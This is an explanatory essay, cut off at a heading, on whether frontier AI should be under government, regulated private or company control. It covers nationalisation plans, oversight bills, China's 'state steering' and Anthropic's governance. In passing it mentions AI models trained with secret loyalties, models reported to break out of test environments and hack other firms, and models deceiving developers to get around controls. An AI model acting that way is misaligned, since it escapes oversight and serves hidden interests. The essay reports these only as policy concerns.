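Politicians have mostly discussed measures much milder than a takeover. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in AI companies and called the idea a "partnership" that would give Americans part of the profits. Officials and executives had already discussed a voluntary transfer of shares, with dividends for every household. Altman had first suggested this to Trump in early 2025. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, the *Financial Times* reported in July that Altman was proposing a 5% contribution from each leading AI company.

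In an interview later published on 1 October, Trump said he would not nationalise the frontier companies. But on taking a stake, he said "I might. Maybe I could do that", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic and the administration have denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

At Parekh's valuation of $1.2 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $60 billion, or about $450 for each American household. But a 5% shareholder can be outvoted by the others, and it cannot order the company to hand over a model, delay a release or let inspectors watch the training. Of the four powers described earlier, the stake would transfer only a small part of ownership. The June order against Anthropic gave the government far more command than the stake would.

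Trump's precedent is the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which he says has made about $60 billion. The government got very little control in that deal, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

Senator Sanders's bill would go much further, because the public fund would have votes and board seats as well as half the shares. Sanders wrote that this would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they meet only occasionally and do not supervise training runs. A government could get a veto more cheaply through a "golden share", a single share with special rights. The Trump administration already holds ordinary stakes, golden shares and rights to buy stock in roughly 20 companies, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that Lichtenberg cites.

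Huang also doubts the financial case. In an interview with Boak (2026), *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*, he argued that Americans already benefit from the companies through their investments, taxes and jobs. That is a fair reply to people who want a dividend, but it does not address Aschenbrenner's worry about who commands the weapon. A government stake could even add to that worry, because a government that profits from a company's growth has a reason to be lenient with it.

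### How a takeover could work

Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Governments have used it to expand aluminium and titanium production and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, to redirect medical supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse explains how the government might use it to create a single AI project without buying any company. The president would first require companies to accept contracts "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", then use the power to allocate scarce materials and facilities to direct advanced chips and data centres to the government's project. No one else would have the computing power to train a frontier model, so competition would end even without a law banning it.

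Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, but experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The act is also better suited to physical goods such as steel than to software. A government can order a set number of a known product, such as ventilators, but it is much less clear that it can order a company to create a new model whose behaviour nobody can specify exactly.

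A president who wanted to seize an AI company would probably need Congress to pass a new law. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Even if Congress passed such a law, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution would still require "just compensation" for taking private property, so Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would almost certainly fail in court.

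Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at market price would cost at least $2.4 trillion, twelve times the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders give as the annual federal research budget. That excludes Google and Meta, whose AI work the government would have to separate from the rest of their businesses. A fall in share prices would lower the cost, and the government could cause one just by threatening the companies.

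*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard, an anonymous writer who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier company, describes one way the government could gain influence over a lab. Investors grow afraid that the state will take the company's technology, its valuation falls, and it can no longer pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government then rescues it in return for seats on the board. The scenario assumes that a determined government will eventually overcome the legal obstacles. It might, but litigation takes months or years, and the national-security argument is about a lead that may last only months.

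### One project or several

Aschenbrenner's plan would combine the leading companies' work in one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with leaving several projects to compete. The paper is labelled a rough research note, but it follows the consequences further than most advocates on either side do.

Competing companies have an incentive to neglect safety to finish first, and merging them would remove most of that incentive. Forethought thinks the benefit may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside a single project can race one another, regulation could slow all the companies at once, and competition can also improve safety when companies examine each other's models or customers prefer the safer product.

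A government-run project could lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. If all Western developers pooled their chips, they might move faster and build a longer lead, which would give them time to stop and check that their systems are safe. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, stealing more technology or blockading Taiwan, which manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. A large government project might also be slower and less inventive than several companies. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

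A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft and better access to the government's security services. It would also be a more valuable target, so attacks would probably come sooner and be stronger. Forethought therefore expects merging projects to help more against terrorists and weaker states than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. The government could also provide strong security for several companies, or require them to have it.

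It is much clearer that a single project would concentrate power. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself, whereas competing companies have to sell good models at tolerable prices, which gives everyone else access to them. Competitors also have the expertise and motive to expose one another's abuses, such as secret loyalties, where an AI system is trained to covertly serve a particular person or group. With a single project, few outsiders would be able to detect this. The project would also be closer to the White House than each of several companies could be, because the president's attention is limited, which would make a coup from within government easier.

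Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, but stresses how uncertain this is. It lists findings that would change its conclusion, such as evidence that the government can secure one project but not several, or that China cannot keep up. It also acknowledges that the conclusion depends on how it weighs different dangers. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many researchers' estimates.

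People who give a higher figure can reply that every additional project adds another chance of disaster, since a single failure might be enough to cause one. If each of n projects has an independent chance p of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, one project carries a 5% risk and four carry about 18.5%.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which is doubtful because companies train their models in similar ways. If a flaw in those shared methods were the only danger, either all four projects would fail or none would, and the risk would be 5% however many projects there were. A merged project's p might also be lower if it used its lead to slow down, or higher if nobody outside could criticise its work. The reply also does not apply to the abuse of power. If one of four competing models has a secret loyalty, the other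 three can help people detect and resist it, but with a single model people would have no comparable help. Whether to merge therefore depends largely on whether one worries more about accidents or about the abuse of power.

### What the government would get

The government could win in court and still fail to get what it wanted. Jhallard's main argument is that a frontier company depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people have not written down. Researchers often cannot say why one training run succeeded and another disappointed. They choose settings partly by instinct, and the judgement of a few can decide whether a company leads or falls behind. A state that seized the chips and weights still couldn't make researchers stay or work late. Many of the most important people are already rich, and California law lets them join a competitor whenever they like.

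In jhallard's scenario, the government forces a company to stop its model from refusing certain military work. Three or four senior people leave within a month, managers reorganise their teams, the next model is late, and customers go elsewhere. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. jhallard says the specifics are invented. The main real example is Meta, which hired leading researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and still had not caught up when jhallard wrote in early 2026. By November, Meta had the fourth-placed model on Arena. A rich buyer can apparently rebuild a team in about a year and a half, but that is a long time in this industry, and Meta paid salaries that Schneier and Sanders would refuse to pay.

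A secret project would also lose many foreign staff, because frontier companies employ many people on visas and most classified work requires American citizenship. The June order briefly imposed a similar rule, barring Anthropic's non-citizen employees from its newest models.

This obstacle may shrink as AI does more of the research and companies need fewer irreplaceable people. A government can control fifteen executives far more easily than two hundred researchers, as jhallard points out. The government might therefore do better to wait, an option jhallard calls "nationalization by patience". But the same change would also make a takeover more dangerous, because it would remove the people best placed to refuse an improper order.

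The project would also need money every year. Lichtenberg reports that Elon Musk's xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Anthropic was doing much better by May 2026, when it had sales running at almost $47 billion a year and was approaching its first profitable quarter. But a government that withheld the best models from customers for security reasons would lose this income and have to replace it with taxes.

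### Safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does. The most important is a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or reject the training of each major new model. Either staff or leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project would need to show it was safe before moving to the next stage. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people responsible for reducing a danger did not also measure it. The board would limit how much research AI systems could do by themselves. Other staff would run internal audits, follow foreign projects and develop ways to verify an international agreement.

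Information would have to reach leaders quickly. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the United States set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who thought the project unsafe could stay anonymous by sending a representative to argue their case.

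Most of these measures help leaders learn about dangers, so they are less useful when the leaders themselves are the danger. One of the seven does include a plan for responding to an internal seizure of power. In a 2024 note, Forethought asked what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances "once it has huge amounts of power", and said it had seen no convincing plan for this.

The note's most promising suggestion is to give the project less power from the start. It would do only the basic training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. People outside the project would then always have AI nearly as good as its own. Rules could also forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the project would share its models only as long as the government required it to, whereas a company has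 to share its technology with customers to avoid bankruptcy.

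## The case for private ownership under government oversight

People who favour regulated private ownership want to keep the commercial pressure that makes companies share their technology, and to give officials the power to stop a dangerous release. Companies would still hire the researchers, raise the money and own the models. The government would set limits, inspect the work and, in the stronger versions, refuse permission. The main AI safety bills before Congress in 2026 take this form. This approach is also fairly consistent with polls, in which most Americans want the government to have authority over AI but doubt that it would regulate well.

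Supporters of government oversight object to letting AI companies regulate themselves. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She argued that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards. The signatories, which range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, say outsiders can't tell whether companies keep even their own safety commitments.

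A government takeover would also answer that complaint, so supporters of oversight need a reason to keep the companies private. They want companies to build the models and officials to approve their release. A company then cannot release a model on its own, and officials, who have no model themselves, cannot use one against political opponents. Private ownership would also leave several companies in business, so a customer or engineer who objected to one could go to another.

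Other dangerous industries already combine private ownership with government oversight. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) cites nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons, where the government defines the hazard and independent examiners check the safeguards. The Pentagon's suppliers own their factories, but the Pentagon stations its own staff inside them to watch the work.

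With AI, the separation is already less clear than this suggests, because the government buys the models as well as overseeing them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes reports that the National Security Agency, the main American electronic spying service, was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A government that buys the best models and also decides who else may have them holds both powers the scheme is supposed to divide.

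### What an official can learn and order

"Oversight" can mean anything from requiring a company to publish a web page to a ban punishable by prison. Forms of oversight differ in how much officials learn and what they can do in response.

| Instrument | What the official learns | What the official can order |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What the company writes about its models and safety plans | Publication, with a fine for silence or false statements |
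| Incident reporting | What has already gone wrong | A report by a deadline |
| Audit | Whether the company follows its plan or a legal standard | Access to records, and sometimes corrections |
| Pre-release testing | What a finished model can do | Access to the model, but a delay only if the law adds that power |
| Licensing | Whatever an applicant must show to get permission | Refusal, conditions or withdrawal of the licence |
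| Prohibition | Little, unless inspectors look for breaches | An end to the work |

Disclosure works mainly because outsiders such as journalists, investors and rival engineers read what the company publishes. It also makes the company's promises enforceable in court. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

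If an auditor checks a company against its own safety plan, a company that promised very little will pass easily. The September coalition therefore insisted that the government set the standards.

Pre-release testing is often a weaker check than it sounds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework built around a compulsory test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. The requirement would therefore constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to test on time.

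Licensing reverses this default, because the company has to wait if the licensing official is slow. This makes licensing much safer when the regulator is overworked, but much more dangerous if the regulator is hostile, since it can hurt a company by doing nothing.

An emergency order falls between the two. Companies release models freely, but an official who finds a serious danger can stop a particular one. Though easy to write into law, this power is hard to use well. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* discusses what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order it, and whether anyone has rehearsed the procedure.

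A ban on superintelligence would be the simplest rule to state, but regulators would have to recognise a superintelligent system before it exists. An inspector can take a sample of a banned chemical, whereas officials enforcing this ban would have to forecast what a training run will produce, or ban large training runs in general and stop a good deal of harmless work too.

### Laws and orders in force

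California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the two weakest instruments. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and all covered developers must warn an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials therefore learn a little about systems the public has never seen, but they cannot order a company to hold a model back.

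New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets the same revenue threshold, also requires published frameworks, and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require large developers to have an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

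The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first offence. In May 2026, Anthropic was selling at a rate of almost $47 billion a year, or $1 million about every 11 minutes. The laws will probably work more through embarrassment and lawsuits than through fines.

Even the main sponsors of the three state laws think companies need to do more. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to coordinate the pace of development and wrote that this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), points out that how California carries out its law will still matter elsewhere.

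The European Union has gone further than any American state. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). A company with sales of $47 billion could be fined up to $1.4 billion. But companies don't need a licence to release a model, and the Commission has to build a case to have one withdrawn.

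US Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 is weaker in law than any of these. It sets up a voluntary 30-day process through which companies can give the government access to a model before release, for classified tests under confidentiality rules. Mills (2026) notes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Fried reads the order as a requirement, which goes beyond its terms but may be close to how it works in practice, since several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access. President Biden's 2023 order was stricter and invoked the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety-test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

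No American safety law in force lets an official block the release of an AI model, but the Commerce Department stopped one in June 2026 by applying export controls to Anthropic's models.

### The bills before Congress

Congress was considering stronger oversight measures well before 2026. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. A 2025 Senate bill proposed a testing programme whose results would help Congress decide whether to require licences.

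The most detailed plan in the House is the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, developed it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the legal research group LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state AI laws, and Trahan agreed partly because of what Mythos could do in cyberattacks.

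The act would set three tiers of requirements, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation" and give it access to unredacted records at any time.

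The verifier would judge whether a company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. People could disagree widely about whether the benefits outweigh the risk. For example, a model that might cure several diseases could pass with a level of risk that most people would reject in a power station.

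If the verifier saw an imminent catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only after making a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate defiance would be a crime.

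The revenue thresholds exempt start-ups, but they would also exempt a well-funded company that sold nothing while it worked in secret on superintelligence. Such a company would avoid the framework, the audit and the verifier, although the Secretary could still issue an emergency order if someone told the government about the work. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary includes no power to lower them.

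The rival House plan is the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs and two colleagues outlined on 19 November but which has no legislative text yet. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models. These measures look much like the FRONTIER Act's. The clearest difference is that the SAFE AI Act would set a minimum that states could exceed, whereas the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The FRONTIER Act's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind of law this bar is aimed at.

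Writing for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the states' rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The September coalition fears that Congress will replace strong state laws with a weaker federal one. Londono is right that fifty sets of rules would be a nuisance, though the three state laws so far are very similar. State laws also matter for the question of control, because if only the federal government can regulate frontier AI, one president can decide not to.

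Other proposals differ in the power they would give the government to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill*, 2026). Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would place a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, again in return for overriding state law (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a larger federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

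Senator Sanders's bill of 23 September is the most restrictive of these proposals. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). His separate plan for a public shareholding would give the public half of whatever the companies earn from more powerful AI, but the ban would stop them from building the most powerful kind. Sanders could answer that he wants the public to share in ordinary AI and nobody to have superintelligence. The ban is also the only proposal that tries to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive advantage, while the others try to supervise whoever might gain one.

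### How small controls become command

Soft nationalisation means growing government control over companies that stay privately owned. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will move towards it in stages. Officials would first monitor the work through reports, tests and records of large computing clusters. They would then gain access to training runs, limit who may use certain models and set rules on publishing weights. The next stage would add classified versions of models, secure sites and government priority when chips or electricity run short. The government would formally take over the companies only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

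The result would probably resemble the arms industry, where private firms depend on government contracts, employ staff with security clearances and give the government priority in an emergency. Because each control can be justified on its own, the government could end up commanding frontier AI without Congress ever voting on whether it should.

Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation has already begun. He counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls, the allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes as forms of it. That definition is too broad to be very useful. Boeing relies on military orders and needs federal approval for its aircraft and many of its exports, but few people would call it nationalised.

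A more useful test is whether the government can make a company do things that no law requires. A veto can give officials this power, even though on paper it only lets them block things, because a company that will soon need a permit has a strong reason to grant them favours. The more permits it needs, the more favours they can ask for. The June restrictions on Anthropic seem to have worked this way. The Commerce Department reportedly lifted them after the company promised access to future models, even though the executive order had just made such access voluntary.

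Whether one person can use the government's controls together matters more than how many controls there are. A president who directs emergency orders, contracts and export rules comes close to commanding an AI company. If a court supervises the emergency orders, a separate agency awards the contracts and Congress sets the export rules, a company that annoys one of them can still get fair treatment from the others.

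Kalash's remedy for state shareholdings follows the same logic. He proposes that a separate public fund hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended, and that no ministry that regulates or buys AI be involved in it. He also wants a rule that state ownership doesn't exempt a company from competition law or liability, or entitle it to an automatic rescue. Such a passive stake would only share out the money, as Kalash intends.

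### China's version

China shows how far a state can direct AI companies without owning them. Its leading developers are formally private or partly private, and The Cairo Review calls the government's method "state steering".

One way China's government can control AI developers is through access to computing power. The body that supervises the country's central state-owned companies is pushing them to build more data centres, and the current five-year plan provides for leasing computing power and for monitoring and dispatching it nationally. Officials can give favoured developers access to these data centres and leave others to find chips elsewhere, which American export controls make difficult.

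The government also influences developers through procurement. Its "AI Plus" policy calls for the use of AI in factories, public services and scientific research, where many of the buyers are public bodies or state-owned firms. A developer that follows official priorities can expect customers, places in consortia and a say in technical standards.

Licensing is the most direct of the three. Developers must file or register models with the authorities and face cybersecurity reviews and data rules. Officials can therefore delay a product without giving the company orders about its research.

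Beijing has reasons to use this power sparingly. Frontier work depends on a small number of engineers, on commercial customers and on contact with researchers abroad, and a company that answered mainly to bureaucrats could fall behind even with privileged access to chips. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy. According to the Cairo Review, China would nationalise a company outright only in extreme cases, such as a war over Taiwan or an indispensable company's refusal to follow official guidance, and even then would first try tighter licensing and closer party supervision.

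It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers have been deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. But a lack of public evidence means less in a country where journalists can't investigate the army.

The American and Chinese governments have many of the same tools for controlling companies, but they differ more in how far a company can resist. Anthropic publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms and stayed in business, and an American company can sue its own government with some hope of winning. A Chinese company has much less room to do either. If American officials gained the same controls as Chinese officials, without courts and newspapers to limit their use, private ownership would protect American companies about as much as it protects Chinese ones.

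The US and Chinese governments can also each cite the other's behaviour as a reason to tighten control over their AI companies. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let private values override its security claims, while many Americans regard Chinese developers as effectively state-owned.

### Who would regulate the regulator?

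Industries often capture their regulators, so that officials come to serve the companies they oversee. The FRONTIER Act would create a clear risk of this, because each of the largest developers would choose and pay its own verifier. Before the 2008 crash, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to a great many bad securities. Fathom, which supports the act, hopes for a competitive market in verifiers, but verifiers may compete by being lenient if companies choose whom to hire.

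The act addresses this by licensing the verifiers and having Congress's auditors report every year on how independent they are. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a safer plan. The government would do the checking itself at first and hand it over gradually as a sound private market developed, while keeping the power to act. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five frontier companies to examine, government assessors could be faster as well as more independent. This seems right, since five companies are hardly enough to sustain a private inspection market of the kind that makes sense for thousands of restaurants.

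Regulation can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, and Jensen Huang suspected that some large companies wanted this. The American laws and bills partly avoid the problem by exempting smaller developers from the costly duties. Requiring a licence for every frontier model would be harder to defend on this point, because a newcomer would have to pay lawyers before it had a product to sell.

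Officials also depend on what companies write down, and the people best able to spot an omission work for the company. Examiners placed inside the company are meant to solve this problem, because someone who sits in on meetings can notice when a question goes unanswered. The office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, that would let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures on how much AI development their own AI systems do, including work that no human reviewed. Those figures would help show whether an intelligence explosion is starting, and evaluators could not get them by testing a finished model. Whistleblower protections, which California already has, help officials learn what a company leaves out.

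None of this helps unless the government employs people who understand the answers. The FRONTIER Act would give its new Under Secretary for AI Security 180 days to write three sets of rules. The Under Secretary would also have to receive reports and license verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill establishes this office in a single line of its definitions. Congress could fix that by funding the office and adding a few pages to the bill.

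Political abuse is harder to fix. A president could delay a critic's model, approve a donor's, or demand changes to what a model tells voters. Secrecy makes this easier. The White House described its framework for reviewing models to a few technology companies but did not publish it, and the non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

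Supporters of regulation reply that officials already have the power to restrict models and that a good law would limit it. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for every order, send it to Congress and, if the company asked, justify it at a hearing. The company could then go to court. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the act. That would make it harder to improvise with export law, although an official who gave a different reason, such as foreign espionage, might still be able to.

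These limits are worth having, but the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary, and the president can dismiss the Secretary at will. A 45-day provisional order could also use up much of a model's commercial life before a judge ruled on it. An independent commission whose members the president couldn't easily dismiss would be a stronger protection, if the courts allowed one.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful federal activity". The verifiers and emergency orders would protect the public from a company's model and from criminals who misused it, but they would not apply when the government used the same model lawfully. These protections would do very little to reassure someone who mainly fears the state.

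## The case for control by companies or by individuals

People who mainly fear the state have two alternatives. They can leave frontier AI with the companies, under the same general laws as any other business, or spread the models so widely that no company or government can control them. Supporters of both options believe power is safest when rivals share it, but they disagree about whether a handful of companies is enough or millions of people are needed.

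### The objection to political control

Adam Thierer makes the general case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both outright government ownership and what he calls "soft" nationalisation, meaning government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. He sees markets as a way to discover which companies, products and ideas work, by trying many and letting the unsuccessful ones fail. A government that partly owned the AI industry would have to decide which companies to support and which designs to develop, and Thierer expects politics to drive those decisions.

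The history of AI partly supports Thierer's argument. OpenAI was a small laboratory when it bet on very large language models. Many experts doubted the idea, and a government committee might easily have backed something else. But public money produced the atomic bomb and the moon landing. Each project had one goal, and engineers could tell when they had reached it. Thierer's argument therefore applies better to the thousands of uses people might find for AI than to a race for a single capability, which Aschenbrenner wants the state to win.

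Thierer also warns that government ownership of shares in AI companies could threaten speech and freedom. A few chatbots now answer questions for hundreds of millions of people, so a government that owned part of the companies would have some influence over the answers. He prefers broad taxes and regulation that applies across industries. Supporters of a licensing office or a federal AI department disagree because they think AI needs its own rules.

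Mike Masnick objects to the milder idea of a government shareholding. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), he asks how the public would get its money and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. The second worry is reasonable because the shares could fall as quickly as they have risen. Masnick quotes a value of $42.6 billion for 5% of OpenAI, based on the company's March valuation. Parekh's valuation a few months later would make the same stake worth about $60 billion, a gain of about $17 billion.

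Masnick's more serious charge is that the stake would be protection money, with "Donald Trump demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". Companies that paid could expect gentler treatment than those that didn't, and a company that feared the president would find it harder to refuse him anything else. Masnick offers no direct evidence of a threat, and Altman had suggested the idea in early 2025, which fits an attempt to win favour at least as well as it fits extortion. Either way, the government would have a financial reason to prefer some companies to others.

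### Rivals that check one another

Supporters of company control expect rivals to restrain a company's directors, so they don't need to believe that the directors are good people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

Rivals also have the skill to examine one another's claims. In September an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could, without human help, build complete exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a computer. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) relied on that finding in its investigation. Few people outside the frontier companies could have done the test as well, although a company has an interest in finding its competitor's model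 dangerous.

A private company can also refuse a government, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon asked for wider military use. Officials inside a state project would find this much harder, because the order would come from their employer. But the leading companies are close in ability, so a government that one of them refuses can usually go to another. This competition makes refusals safer for the public, since no single company can force concessions from the country by withholding its AI, but also less effective. A refusal would constrain the government only if every leading company joined in, or if the company refusing had a model nobody else could match.

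### What binds a company from within

Frontier companies publish policies on how they test their models and what they will do about dangerous results. OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it starts from a threat, works out which abilities would make that threat real, and builds tests for them. The company also warns against assuming that current training methods will make models safe by default.

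These policies give outsiders commitments to hold a company to, and California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But each company writes its own framework and can change it. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The least careful company could therefore lower the standard for the others.

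Anthropic has gone further and built restraints into its ownership. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance.

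Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Who holds it | Class | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public investors | A | At most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| A company owned by the seven co-founders | F, one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | T, one share | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
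| Employees other than the founders | E | A few limited matters | No |
| Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | N | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Under this arrangement, investors who wanted to rush out a dangerous model could not outvote the founders or replace the board. Public shareholders would have influence mainly when most of the founders could not agree, because the founders' votes would then follow the public vote. The founders also keep their votes while giving their money away. Each has pledged to give up 80% of their equity, but their joint control ends only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

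The trust is meant to restrain the founders. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees often own stock and have usually chosen to work for these founders, so they are imperfect judges of a dispute between the founders and the trust.

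Outsiders can't check exactly how that would work, because the agreement that governs the trust is not public. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, also noticed a gap in the arrangements before the share sale. The trust could choose four of the seven directors but had left one seat empty, so the board could tie, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. With his casting vote, the three directors the trust had not chosen could have outvoted the three it had. The trust could have closed the gap by filling the seat, but until it did, its right to choose a majority of the directors did not guarantee it control of the board.

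Lichtenberg describes the four current trustees as the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national-security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but lack the expertise to oversee AI safety. That lack might matter less than he thinks, since their main job is choosing directors. But the directors will depend on Anthropic's own staff to tell them when a model is dangerous. The trust does more to protect the company's purpose from its investors than to protect the public from its founders, and it does nothing about pressure from competitors.

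### A proposal for agreed limits

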